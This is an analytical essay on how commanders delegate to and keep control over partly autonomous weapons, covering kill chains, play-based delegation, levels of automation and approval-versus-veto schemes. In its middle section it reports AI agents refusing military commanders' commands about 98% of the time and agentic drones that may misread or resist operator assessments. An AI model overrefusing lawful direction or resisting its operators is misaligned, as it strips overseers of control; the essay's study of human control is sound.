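# Commanders' trust in machines that carry out orders: human-machine teaming and control over weapons

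## What commanders hand over to machines

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines share a task and adjust to each other. Armed forces use the term for arrangements as different as a tank whose gun swings onto a target when the commander touches a screen, a supply convoy in which driverless trucks follow a crewed one, and a fighter pilot with uncrewed aircraft flying ahead. In each, a person gives an order and software carries out some or all of it. When the order may end in an attack, it matters a great deal whether the person has good reason to rely on the machine and whether they still control the weapon.

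### The work of a tank commander and a drone operator

The American Abrams tank has a crew of four, and the U.S. Army's *Tank Platoon* (2012) sets out who does what. The commander directs the tank's movement, sends reports, points the gun in roughly the right direction and gives the fire commands. The gunner searches for targets, aims and fires. The loader feeds the gun and watches the rear, and the driver picks covered routes and helps scan for targets. The jobs overlap on purpose. Everybody searches for targets, and the gunner takes command if the commander cannot continue.

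The commander must also maintain situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. He uses his optics, the radio and a digital display to do this. For example, he might see dust behind a ridge, connect it with a radio report of enemy tanks and turn his gun towards the gap where he expects them to come out.

On a large armed drone such as the U.S. Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, a remote pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons while a sensor operator points the cameras. Software can do much of the flying. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, notes that drones can hover or orbit at a fixed altitude, return to their take-off point or follow waypoints chosen by the operator. He still classes them as human-controlled because the pilots direct the mission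 and are responsible for what happens.

Delegation means giving a machine a task and the limits within which it may choose how to do it. For example, a drone ordered to "orbit this village, stay above 3,000 metres, keep out of the neighbouring country's airspace" does the flying while the operator does the watching. Once the flying needs little attention, one person can take on more aircraft. The number of machines one person can supervise effectively is called the fan-out. An operator who can watch three roads with three drones, but loses track of events when a fourth drone is added, has a fan-out of three.

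In tanks, software and machinery have taken over some jobs completely. The gunner measures the range with a laser, and the fire-control computer calculates the ballistic solution and applies it to the gun, according to the U.S. Army's *Training Circular 3-20.31-120 Gunnery* (2025). In the prototype of the M1E3, the next Abrams, an autoloader replaces the loader, and the other three crew members sit in the hull and operate the turret remotely, according to El Cronista's *The Army's next Abrams tank is a hybrid*.

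Software can assist with other jobs, such as the search for targets. A planned voice-control program called Anura would let an Abrams crew switch radio networks, turn a camera, send a report or task a drone by speaking. Centrum.cz's *Řekneš a tank poslechne*, on the October 2026 agreement behind the plan, reports that no M1E3 prototype carried the program yet and that the two companies involved had excluded gunfire from its controls. Their reason was that voice control of radios, sensors, displays and drones is easy to verify and certify as safe, unlike voice control of gunfire.

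People still judge whether the object in the sight is an enemy, give the order to fire on it, and answer for that order.

### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to checking the result a kill chain. The U.S. Army has a standard version for weapons whose crews aim at what they can see. Its stated purpose, quoted in Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*, is to bring suitable fire quickly onto a confirmed threat while reducing harm to the army's own side and to bystanders. The sequence can be summarized in five steps: detect, identify, decide, fire and assess.

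In an Abrams with no targeting software beyond its ballistic computer, the gunner spots a vehicle, recognises it as a tank and calls out "TANK, ONE-FOUR-HUNDRED", giving the type and the range of 1,400 metres. The loader calls "UP" when the gun is ready. The commander looks at the target himself, weighs the gunner's report and says "FIRE". The gunner fires. The crew then checks whether the shot did what the commander wanted and whether anything else is out there.

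The third step in the sequence matters most. The U.S. Army's *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025) explains the prompts that instructors give crews on the range, which require the commander to positively identify the threat before he orders fire. A separate instruction, the weapons control status, sets the general permission to fire. Under "weapons free," the crew may fire at a target that it has not positively identified as friendly. The Army treats both as safeguards against killing its own soldiers.

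Engagement authority is the right to decide to attack a particular target. When a commander orders a gunner to fire at a target, the commander holds that authority, even though the gunner pulls the trigger. A machine could therefore replace the gunner without taking over any of the commander's authority. Most disputes about weapons software are about whether a given design replaces only the gunner or also makes some of the commander's decisions.

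An American prototype, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), shows how much software can do before a person fires. It scans the surroundings with a sensor on the turret and gives the crew pictures of possible targets. According to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020), when the user touches a picture, the gun turns to aim at the centre of that object. The software then recommends ammunition and a setting such as single shot or burst, which the user can change. After headlines about robotic killing machines, Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the software has no means of pulling the trigger.

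ATLAS acts as a decision-support system when it lists targets and suggests ammunition. Such software makes recommendations, for example a target identification, and leaves the decision to a person. Nobody reviews the swing of the gun as a recommendation, because the machine is automatically executing an order that the commander gave with his finger. Since one machine can advise at one step and execute at another, it makes more sense to classify the steps than the machine.

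Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action, so software decides which particular target to attack. In September 2026, a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a description with the same core elements. Active protection systems on some tanks, such as the Israeli Trophy, already fit this definition. They detect incoming rockets or missiles and shoot at them, because a crew could not react in time. Claims that drones in Ukraine have selected and killed soldiers without human oversight remain unproven.

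| Step | Advice | Automated execution | Autonomous selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software marks possible targets | Crew or software | Software |
| Identify | Software suggests, commander confirms | Commander | Software, using stored descriptions |
| Decide | Commander | Commander | Software, within limits that people set beforehand |
| Fire | Gunner | Software aims and, in some designs, fires after the order | Software |
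| Assess | Crew | Crew | Software or crew |

A common shorthand places the human in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop approves each attack, as the ATLAS user does. A human on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it, like an air-defence officer who can override a battery that engages missiles by itself. A human out of the loop takes no part after activation, as with a drone that hunts for vehicles in a marked area after losing its radio link. Researchers have since divided automation into finer levels.

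The ATLAS commander decides, but he chooses from pictures that software selected, and a well-camouflaged gun that the software missed will not be among them. The crew can still search for itself, and The Drive's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* quotes an Army psychologist who described the software as a second searcher alongside the soldier. How the trigger is wired does not determine whether crews keep searching once a screen does it for them.

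### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust is a person's expectation that a machine will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. A platoon leader who expects a robotic vehicle to find its way through a wood trusts it, even while it is still parked. Reliance is letting the machine do the task or following its advice, as the platoon leader does when he sends the vehicle into the wood.

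Trust and reliance often go together, but people can rely on a machine they distrust. In one exercise in the new American gunnery manual, a tank crew firing from a defensive position has less than 57 seconds to defeat four targets, ranging from troops at 400 metres to a moving tank at 2,200 metres. If the gunner suspects that the computer has miscalculated how far to aim ahead of the moving tank, he will probably fire on its solution anyway, because he has no time to work out a better one. The crew of a tank with an autoloader relies on it because there is no fourth soldier to load the gun.

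A commander may fully expect the software's labels to be correct and still not act on them, because his orders require him to identify the target himself.

This makes trust hard to measure. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists measures including questionnaires, recordings of brain activity, analysis of facial expressions, and behaviour such as willingness to take a system's advice. The behavioural measure infers an attitude from an act, so by that measure the hurried gunner trusts his computer. A figure for "trust" from an experiment therefore means little unless we know whether the participants could have done without the machine.

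A commander's trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs in the conditions at hand. Suppose a recognition program identifies vehicles well in open desert and badly among trees. A commander with calibrated trust expects good labels in the desert and poor ones in the forest. He over-trusts the program if he expects good labels in both places, and under-trusts it if one bad day in the forest makes him switch it off in the desert. Konaev and colleagues warned in 2021 that systems built on machine learning, which derive their rules from data, performed well in stable test environments but could not yet reliably handle new situations. If that is also true of this program, a crew that learned to trust it on a familiar range will probably trust it too much in combat.

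Automation bias is following wrong machine advice, or missing something because the machine raised no alert. A gunner shows this bias if he fires at a friendly vehicle because the screen marked it as hostile, or overlooks an enemy vehicle in plain view because the screen put no box around it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgment, as when a commander dismisses a correct warning about a tree line because the software wrongly flagged a burnt-out car there the day before.

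### From dividing the work to sharing it

The research behind these terms began with the question of which jobs to give people and which to give machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained 11 statements about what each did better. According to the report, computers already surpassed the human brain in the speed and accuracy of deductive reasoning, but nobody had built a machine that reasoned inductively. A designer who took the list literally would automate whatever the machine did better and leave the rest to the operator, though Fitts and his co-authors conceded that they could not foresee what engineers would build. Later critics objected that a machine does more than fill a gap in human ability, because automating one task changes what people must do in the others, often in ways that nobody planned. From the 1970s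 engineers studied the operator's remaining job as "supervisory control", in which the operator sets a goal, a computer pursues it, and the operator watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Soldiers took on this role with autopilots and missile defences.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the idea of the machine as a partner to J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay on "man-computer symbiosis", in which the computer works with a person as a colleague. It contrasts this with Douglas Engelbart's 1962 programme, in which the computer is a tool that extends human intellect. The U.S. Department of Defense later took up Licklider's idea. Konaev and colleagues describe its plans for machines that act as trusted partners, adapt to the state of the humans beside them and anticipate their intentions. They judged that the systems of 2021 were still largely tools. In civilian work, RAND's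 *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) also presents AI as an active partner. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies how the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect people's acceptance of AI, starts from the observation that use of the word "teammate" has outpaced the evidence for it.

### The objection to "teammate"

Shneiderman thinks "teammate" is the wrong word for a machine and that using it in the military does harm. A human teammate can be blamed, disciplined or put on trial, but a computer is never legally or morally liable, and he expects this to stay true in every legal system. Armed forces depend on a chain of command in which somebody answers for each act. He points out that the U.S. Air Force changed its term for "unmanned" vehicles to "remotely piloted" to make clear who was responsible.

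He also objects on practical grounds that people who hear a machine called a teammate will expect it to behave like one. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, whom he quotes, concluded that robots fail as teammates and that people react badly when this expectation isn't met. Gary Klein and colleagues identified ten challenges that designers would have to meet before a machine could be a teammate, including making it predictable, controllable and able to negotiate about goals. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises a similar worry about companies that describe their products in human terms, though it grants that some of these terms, such as "agent," have a respectable technical origin.

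*Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a forum for human-factors researchers, summarises how defenders of the word "teammate" reply. They argue that rescue teams work with dogs, and nobody rules the dog out as a teammate because it lacks human cognition. The comparison holds for coordination, since a dog and its handler adjust to each other, and a tank crew and a robotic scout vehicle might do the same. On responsibility, the comparison supports Shneiderman, because investigators question the handler when a search goes wrong.

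There is less disagreement about responsibility than the quarrel suggests. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, as Konaev and colleagues report them, hold humans responsible for the development, use and outcomes of these systems, and people who speak of trusted partners work under the same principles. The remaining disagreement is about whether such language makes crews expect too much of the machines, which experiments could settle. The question was still open in 2025, when *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* presented a set of essays on it. Whatever the answer, "human-machine teaming" can still be used to mean sharing a task and adjusting to each other.

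If responsibility stays with the commander, he needs enough control to deserve it. Meaningful human control is the standard that human involvement in the use of force must meet to count as real control, though definitions vary. A commander who has two seconds to approve an attack, based on a label he cannot check, is in the loop and holds engagement authority but may control very little. When is a commander justified in relying on a machine that carries out orders, and when does he still control the weapon?

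## How an order becomes a task a machine can carry out

A company commander who is about to take his vehicles through a valley tells a drone operator, "Watch the ridge and report armour until 14:00." A trained operator can fill in the rest. He knows which ridge because they looked at the map together that morning. He takes "armour" to mean enemy armour, and he would also report a missile team, although nobody mentioned one. Before software can carry out the same order, the commander, the operator, or an engineer who wrote the program years earlier has to supply these details.

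### What somebody has to add

The table follows the order from its purpose to the report, with made-up figures.

| Stage | What the commander said or meant | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn the company before tanks can fire into the valley | A warning at least five minutes before a vehicle reaches the crest |
| Tasks | "Watch the ridge" | Take off, fly to an observation point, sweep the camera between two map references, return |
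| Limits | "Until 14:00", and stay out of sight | Start and end times with a time zone, a height band, an airspace boundary, no weapons |
| Assignment | Use whatever is free | Two drones taking turns, because each can watch for only 45 minutes |
| Execution | Nothing; he expects the operator to cope | Responses to wind, cloud, a low battery and other aircraft |
| Report | "Report armour" | A list of vehicle types, a level of certainty, a recipient and a deadline |

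"Armour" takes the most work to define. A recognition program labels what the camera picks up and gives each label a score, so someone must choose which labels count as armour and how high the score has to be. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used such a threshold as a rule of engagement in a fighter simulator, where each participant commanded four uncrewed aircraft. A score above 80% from the combined sensors counted as a recommendation to attack. They deliberately made some scores wrong, so a participant who followed the rule exactly would have attacked decoys. On the ridge, the commander might accept a much lower threshold, because a false report would take only a minute of his attention, while missing a tank could lose him a vehicle and its crew.

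Planning a route also requires numbers. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, worked with U.S. Army researchers on software that represents terrain as a graph for teams of ground robots. The graph connects points on the map with possible paths, and each path has a score that reflects the danger of crossing it and of being seen there. The software looks for a set of routes with low scores and replans as the robots learn more about the ground.

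Suppose a commander orders a robot to reach a ridge and stay out of sight. It could get there in 6 minutes, 4 of them in view of the enemy, or in 9 minutes with only 1 in view. The robot adds extra minutes for each exposed minute and takes the route with the lower total. If each exposed minute adds two, the totals are 6 + (2 × 4) = 14 and 9 + (2 × 1) = 11, so it takes the longer route. If each adds only half a minute, the totals are 8 and 9.5, so it takes the shorter one. The order to stay out of sight has become a weight chosen by an engineer, and the commander may never find out what it is.

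### Scripts

The oldest method is to specify everything in advance. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* compares most autonomous systems so far to elaborate if-then flowcharts. A script for the ridge might be: take off at 11:50, climb to 120 metres, fly to point A, sweep the camera from north to east, send an alert for any object labelled "tank", return if the battery falls below 30%, return at 14:00.

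Engineers can test every branch of such a script, and the operator can read it before take-off. But it covers only the situations somebody thought of. If fog covers the ridge at 12:30 and nobody wrote a line about fog, the drone will film fog until 14:00 and send no alerts. The commander may take the silence to mean there are no tanks.

### Plays

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people could delegate to machines, wanted operators to be able to give instructions in as much or as little detail as the situation allowed. They based their approach on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who already know its outline, work out the details on the field. In software, a play is a named template with a tree of smaller tasks underneath it.

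Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five things that a supervisor can hand over, and all five would fit the ridge:

- a goal ("no tank reaches the crest without my knowing");
- a full or partial plan ("fly to point A, watch for an hour, then move to point B");
- a prohibition ("don't cross the river");
- a stipulation, meaning something the plan must include ("keep the road junction in view");
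- a policy that ranks outcomes ("I would rather have a false alarm than a late warning").

The subordinate has to comply with each of the first four or report that it can't. A planning program can do this for physical limits. If the operator asked one drone with a 45-minute battery to watch until 14:00, the program would reject the order before take-off.

Miller's prototype planned missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. To attack an airfield, the user picked the play "Airfield Denial" and then gave a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software filled in the rest from a template in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out. These five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. A user with more time or less confidence could open each part of the plan and choose details such as whether the aircraft flew in formation.

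Policies are useful when the commander can't foresee the situation. In another of Miller's systems, commanders rated the importance of different kinds of radio traffic between 0 and 1, and software divided the bandwidth accordingly. If the company commander rates the ridge video 0.7 and his superior rates it 0.5, the superior can impose his own rating or have the software use the average, 0.6.

A play also has to specify how much the machine may do without asking. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, sets out seven levels of authority:

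| Level | What the subordinate may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Act without reporting |
| Inform | Act and report what it did |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in |
| Approval | Propose a plan and wait for consent before carrying it out |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan and leave the decision, including who carries it out, to the supervisor |
| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own plan |
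| None | Nothing |

The level can differ from one subtask to the next. The drone over the ridge might have full authority over its flight path and need approval before it moves to a different hill. (The choice between approval and override matters far more when the subtask is an attack.)

Parasuraman, Miller and three colleagues tested the idea in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005). People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints they set by hand, or both. The flexible interface improved results, though the game was simple. Miller conceded that his own mission planner was only a proof of concept whose effect on performance nobody had rigorously tested. He also noted that a machine, like a badly trained subordinate, could cause more work than it saves.

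*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) describes IMPACT, a U.S. Air Force control station that lets one operator direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. The operator requests "air surveillance" at a named place. The software recommends a vehicle by comparing travel time, fuel and conditions, then plots the quickest route around any no-fly zones. The operator can add information the software may lack, such as that haze has made the ordinary camera useless.

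In one experiment, eight people with military experience defended a simulated base with 12 vehicles and 25 plays. They did better on several measures with IMPACT than with a station without plays, and needed fewer mouse clicks. They could call plays by mouse, touch or voice, but of 388 calls they made only three by voice and none by touch. The speech software got about 23% of words wrong even in phrases it was built to recognise. Two operators who spoke their orders forgot to confirm them at once, so those plays took 14 minutes on average to complete. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a commander can still forget to confirm a spoken order on the screen and believe that a drone is on its way.

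Seven experts watched a related play-based system called AIM at a 2018 exercise. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic et al.) reports that all seven expected it to shorten operators' response times, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. These were opinions rather than measurements, and one expert said operators would need to use the system more to learn its nuances and build trust.

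Plays work well for orders that somebody anticipated. "Watch this place until that time" is an obvious play, but the operator would probably have to build his own for "Watch the ridge, but if people start leaving the village, find out why."

### Language models that plan and delegate

The Pentagon is looking for a less rigid method. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by a fleet of vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group helped launch the contest, wants people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled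 drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), the aim is to let any member of the armed forces direct a fleet this way, without a specially trained pilot for each vehicle. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that SpaceX and xAI are among the entrants, but that true swarming remains largely unproven in combat.

In February 2026 a California start-up showed what such software might look like. Scout AI (2026) released a film of its program, Fury Orchestrator, directing a ground vehicle and several drones. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, draws on an interview that the company's chief executive, Colby Adcock, gave to *Wired*, and describes the sequence:

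1. Someone entered a command phrase.
2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) planned the mission and divided it up.
3. Smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, running on the ground vehicle and the drones, received their parts and issued commands to the software that steers and flies.
4. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which searched for the target, an unarmed truck.
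5. One drone flew into the truck and detonated an explosive charge.

According to NextGen Defense, Scout AI's footage shows that another drone observed the strike and produced a report. The planning model controlled the vehicles only indirectly. Scout AI says the model reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes instructions in the structured format the vehicle already accepts.

People chose the objective and entered the command. Scout AI also says the program asks the commander to approve its plan before executing it, and a human operator stays "in the loop for supervision", though a person who only supervises would be on the loop. Jacobs writes that the system carried out the attack without real-time human intervention. These descriptions could both be true if the commander approved the plan once and nobody intervened afterwards. Neither makes clear whether a person confirmed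 that the drone had found the right truck.

The film is weak evidence because Scout AI, which has software to sell, chose the site, the target and the footage, and its release doesn't give the number of attempts. The company expects to need at least another year of development before the system is ready for use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs quotes, thinks the United States has to adopt AI for defence but doubts that anyone can easily verify that such models behave reliably, when similar civilian models sometimes fail at online shopping.

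A language model would probably handle the order "watch the ridge and report armour until 14:00" well. It could work out that "armour" includes tracked troop carriers, that two drones should take turns, and that they need the thermal camera in fog. But this ability to fill in what the order leaves out is also a risk. A play with an empty field stops until the operator fills it in, whereas a language model can insert a plausible guess without the operator noticing that anything was missing.

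### Mission command without a subordinate

Giving a machine a purpose and letting it find the means resembles mission command, the philosophy that NATO and many Western armies have adopted. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Prussian Army. The commander states his intent, the result he wants and the risk he will accept, and trusts subordinates to make local decisions. Orders follow the principle "what not how". For example, a lieutenant who knows he is keeping watch because the company is about to enter the valley will report tanks that appear on a road behind the ridge.

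The method depends on the trust and understanding that the lieutenant and his commander already share. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use, bases mutual trust on competence at the task and makes the commander responsible for ensuring that everybody understands the problem. Soldiers develop this trust and understanding by training together and arguing about exercises afterwards. Miller's plays store a small part of this shared knowledge, such as the fact that an attack on an airfield includes a return flight. A language model has broader general knowledge, but it has not taken part in the company's exercises, and neither it nor the commander has learned the other's habits.

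A lieutenant can also question an order. At 13:10 he might radio, "You've turned back. Do you still want me up here?" Miller's planner can report that an order is impossible, but not that it is pointless. Language models can at least put an objection into words. But according to Defense One (2026), agents built on the best-known models rejected commands from military commanders about 98% of the time in one set of tests. Refusals that frequent don't help a commander spot a bad order. Developers can train the models to refuse less, but if they do so carelessly, the resulting system may not object to anything.

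A machine's lack of accountability is harder to fix. The same Australian doctrine counts accountability among the five elements of command. A lieutenant who uses his freedom badly has to answer for it, and knowing this gives him a reason to decide carefully. A drone has no such reason, because nobody can blame it or put it on trial. Hepworth and colleagues are more hopeful about machines in command structures, but when they ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, they answer "yes and no" for several of them. Machines can receive mission-type orders, but I am wary of concluding from this that a commander can give them the trust that goes with such orders.

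### Where the order breaks down

An order in plain language can still be ambiguous. The ridge may have two crests, and "until 14:00" may mean "leave at 14:00" or "be back by 14:00". The best safeguard is for the software to draw its plan on a map and wait for the commander to accept it. He will notice if the drone is going to the wrong hill, but he is less likely to notice an omission, such as a self-propelled gun that isn't on the list of vehicles to report.

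Commanders leave some limits unstated because they are obvious to people. No commander tells an operator not to circle a drone directly above the company, where it would give away the company's position. But if that spot has the best view of the ridge, planning software that scores only the view will choose it. An engineer can add a prohibition once somebody has thought of it, often after the first accident.

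Circumstances also change. If friendly tanks take the ridge at 13:20, a script keeps sending alerts about them. With a play, an operator who knows this has happened can change the task in a few clicks. Scout AI claims that Fury adjusts its plan as the situation changes, but to adjust correctly here, it would need information about the friendly tanks that the camera may not provide.

A lost radio link makes each of these problems worse, because nobody can correct the machine. Conventional aircraft that lose contact with their pilot follow a fixed set of actions that people approved in advance. A drone might climb to regain the signal, wait for two minutes and fly home. When the task is to watch the ridge, this is safe but may be useless, since the company loses its lookout just when the enemy has started jamming. The drone could instead keep watching and store its reports, or fly back within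 radio range every ten minutes to deliver them. The commander has to choose before take-off, depending on whether he would rather lose the drone or the information.

Losing the link to the operator also changes the machine's authority without anyone deciding to change it. A drone that needs approval to move to another hill has to stay put, but one that may move unless the operator overrides it has full authority in practice, because nobody can override it. An order that relies on an override therefore needs a separate instruction for when the link is lost, and for anything that can't be undone, that instruction should be to stop.

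### Correct and unexpected

In 2026 a test pilot of collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, argued in War on the Rocks that crews will have to stop treating surprising behaviour as a malfunction. The software in these aircraft can find solutions that its operator didn't anticipate, so unexpected behaviour may be correct. The pilot compared the crews' new job to a dog handler's, and warned that crews without guidance will reject anything they don't understand.

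The proposed remedy is an "agent manual" for supervising such software across all types of aircraft. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may have little to do with how hard they are for people. Software that learned close air support inside rectangular areas might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape, such as a curved ridge. Crews would compare the day's task with what the software had trained on, estimate the risk as a probability, and consider how much attention the operator could spare.

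Researchers quoted by Defense One argue for predictable machines. They point out that a drone following waypoints can't misinterpret an instruction or resist an operator's assessment, while an agentic system can do both in ways that nobody has the means to detect under present rules. The fog example shows a drawback of predictability, since the script ran exactly as written and the commander got no warning.

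The test pilot's own evidence supports the case for predictability more than the article suggests. On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the shared software had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area and work out which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn. To reduce the risk of a collision, the pilot took over and ordered a heading chosen before the flight. The surprise was therefore a mistake, which the pilot corrected with a predictable command. The article's example of a good surprise, an uncrewed wingman that saves a pilot by distracting an opponent, is hypothetical.

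In a more difficult example from the article, one corner of a patrol area closes, and the aircraft cuts across instead of following the new boundary because it covers more ground that way. The shortcut may be clever if the commander wanted the whole area searched, but it leaves a gap if he wanted the boundary watched. A manual can teach crews to ask whether the shortcut was correct, but they can answer only if the commander has told them what the patrol was for.

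I agree with the pilot that crews need such a manual, but I think it should be stricter than the article suggests. Judging a surprise takes time, which crews don't have when two aircraft are on converging courses. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, adds that automation saves no work if a person has to follow everything it does, so what the machine reports should depend on what the person delegated. On the ridge, the drone could choose its own observation point and report each move. If it crossed the airspace boundary or changed what it counted as armour, the operator should treat that as a fault, however good the reason looked afterwards.

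## Who may decide to fire: dividing authority between commander and machine

The drone that watched the ridge was unarmed. If it had carried a small missile and nobody had answered its message, it would have held its fire if it needed a person's approval, but attacked if a person could only override it. Engineers have described such arrangements since the 1970s, and armed forces have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

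### Ten levels on one scale

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people could control undersea vehicles through a computer. They listed ten ways of splitting a decision between the two. Here is the list in the form that later researchers use, applied to the armed drone:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator finds the target, decides and fires |
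| 2 | Lists every option, such as all the vehicles in view |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Attacks the suggested target if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then attacks |
| 7 | Attacks, then tells the operator |
| 8 | Attacks, and tells the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Attacks, and tells the operator only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator |

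From level 7 upwards, the levels differ only in what people find out afterwards. This information comes too late to help those hit in a mistaken attack, but a commander who hears about it at once may be able to prevent the next one.

A single number doesn't describe a real weapon well. The ATLAS tank prototype could be at level 1, 4 or 5, depending on whether the level refers to its trigger, its advice on ammunition or how it aims the gun.

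### Four functions, each with its own level

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They pointed out that the old scale mainly covers choosing and acting, although software also collects and interprets information. Their model divides the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each with its own level of automation.

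The table applies the model to a tank with ATLAS and to an invented drone that hunts artillery and lets its operator veto an attack.

| Function | Tank attacking a vehicle | Drone attacking a self-propelled gun |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: a sensor scans the surroundings, though the crew also searches | High: the drone chooses where to fly and look |
| Analysing | Medium: software picks out possible targets, and the commander identifies them | High: software labels the object a self-propelled gun |
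| Deciding | Low: software suggests ammunition, and the commander decides whether to attack | Level 6: the drone attacks unless the operator stops it |
| Acting | Mixed: the gun aims itself after a touch, and a soldier fires | High: the drone flies into the gun |

Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to consider first how a given level of automation affects the people involved, including their workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors are. They accepted high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, provided it was reliable, but wanted lower levels for decisions with serious consequences.

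Many armies would say that they follow this advice, since their software finds and labels targets and a person decides. But automating the analysis can weaken the person's decision. The tank commander can look through his own sight at a vehicle 1,400 metres away and see whether the label is right. The drone operator usually sees only images the software has already analysed, perhaps at lower quality because of a weak radio link. If both approve attacks at level 5, the tank commander's approval is a stronger check, because he can verify the label without relying on the software.

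The levels also leave out how long a person has to decide and what he knows at the time. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, an advisory body, recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy altogether. The levels are still useful for showing what happens if the person does nothing.

### Approval, veto and authority in advance

Under approval, the drone sends a picture of the gun, proposes an attack and waits. If the operator is busy or the link fails, the gun survives and may keep shelling the company. An approval can also become outdated. A gun that was alone in a field when the operator agreed may have a bus beside it 40 seconds later, so careful designers make approvals expire quickly.

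Under a veto, the drone announces that it will attack in, say, 15 seconds unless the operator stops it. A veto suits a defence against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode that works similarly. It is harder to justify against a parked gun, which will probably still be there in two minutes. If the operator doesn't respond, the drone can't detect whether the operator agrees, is looking at another screen, or has a screen that never showed the message. At a minimum, the countdown should start only after the operator's station has confirmed that the message appeared.

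A commander can also give authority in advance. Before launch, he permits the drone to attack self-propelled guns inside a 4 by 4 kilometre square between 13:00 and 15:00. The software then decides which particular object to attack, and nobody approves or vetoes individual attacks. By the definitions used here, this makes the drone an autonomous weapon system, even though a person set all of its limits.

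Those limits can matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose the software mistakes one in every 100 other vehicles for a self-propelled gun. If the square contains 20 other vehicles, the commander should expect about one wrong attack in every five missions. If the square includes a main road on which 400 vehicles pass in two hours, he should expect four wrong attacks on each mission, assuming the drone has enough weapons. He could avoid most of them by moving the edge of the square away from the road or by capping the number of attacks.

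The target class needs the same care. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to recognise and attack preset categories of military target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier with much looser limits, in which ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets and that his side knew everything in the selected area would be dead. His account is not independent proof of how the drones chose their targets. If it is accurate, the people who launched them chose an area but hardly a target class, and a medic or a surrendering soldier in that field would have been in as much danger as anyone else.

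A geographical limit also fails if the drone can't determine its position. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that two Ukrainian drones hit an oil installation in Latvia by mistake in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* mentions, as one possible explanation, that Russian jamming confused autonomous systems. That explanation is speculative, but a commander who grants authority for an area should still ask what the drone does when it can't establish where it is.

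### When review takes longer than the time available

Suppose a proper review of one proposed attack takes 20 seconds, and software sends 12 proposals a minute. Reviewing all 12 would take 240 seconds. The operator has 60, so he can properly review at most three.

If the operator must approve each attack, the other nine proposals wait. At the same rate of proposals, the queue grows by nine a minute, and after ten minutes it contains 90 proposals, or half an hour of work. If the drones attack unless he vetoes within 20 seconds, they attack most of those nine targets before anyone has looked at them. An overworked operator may also speed up, giving each proposal five seconds. His 12 approvals are then recorded as decisions by a human in the loop, although he reviewed none of the proposals properly.

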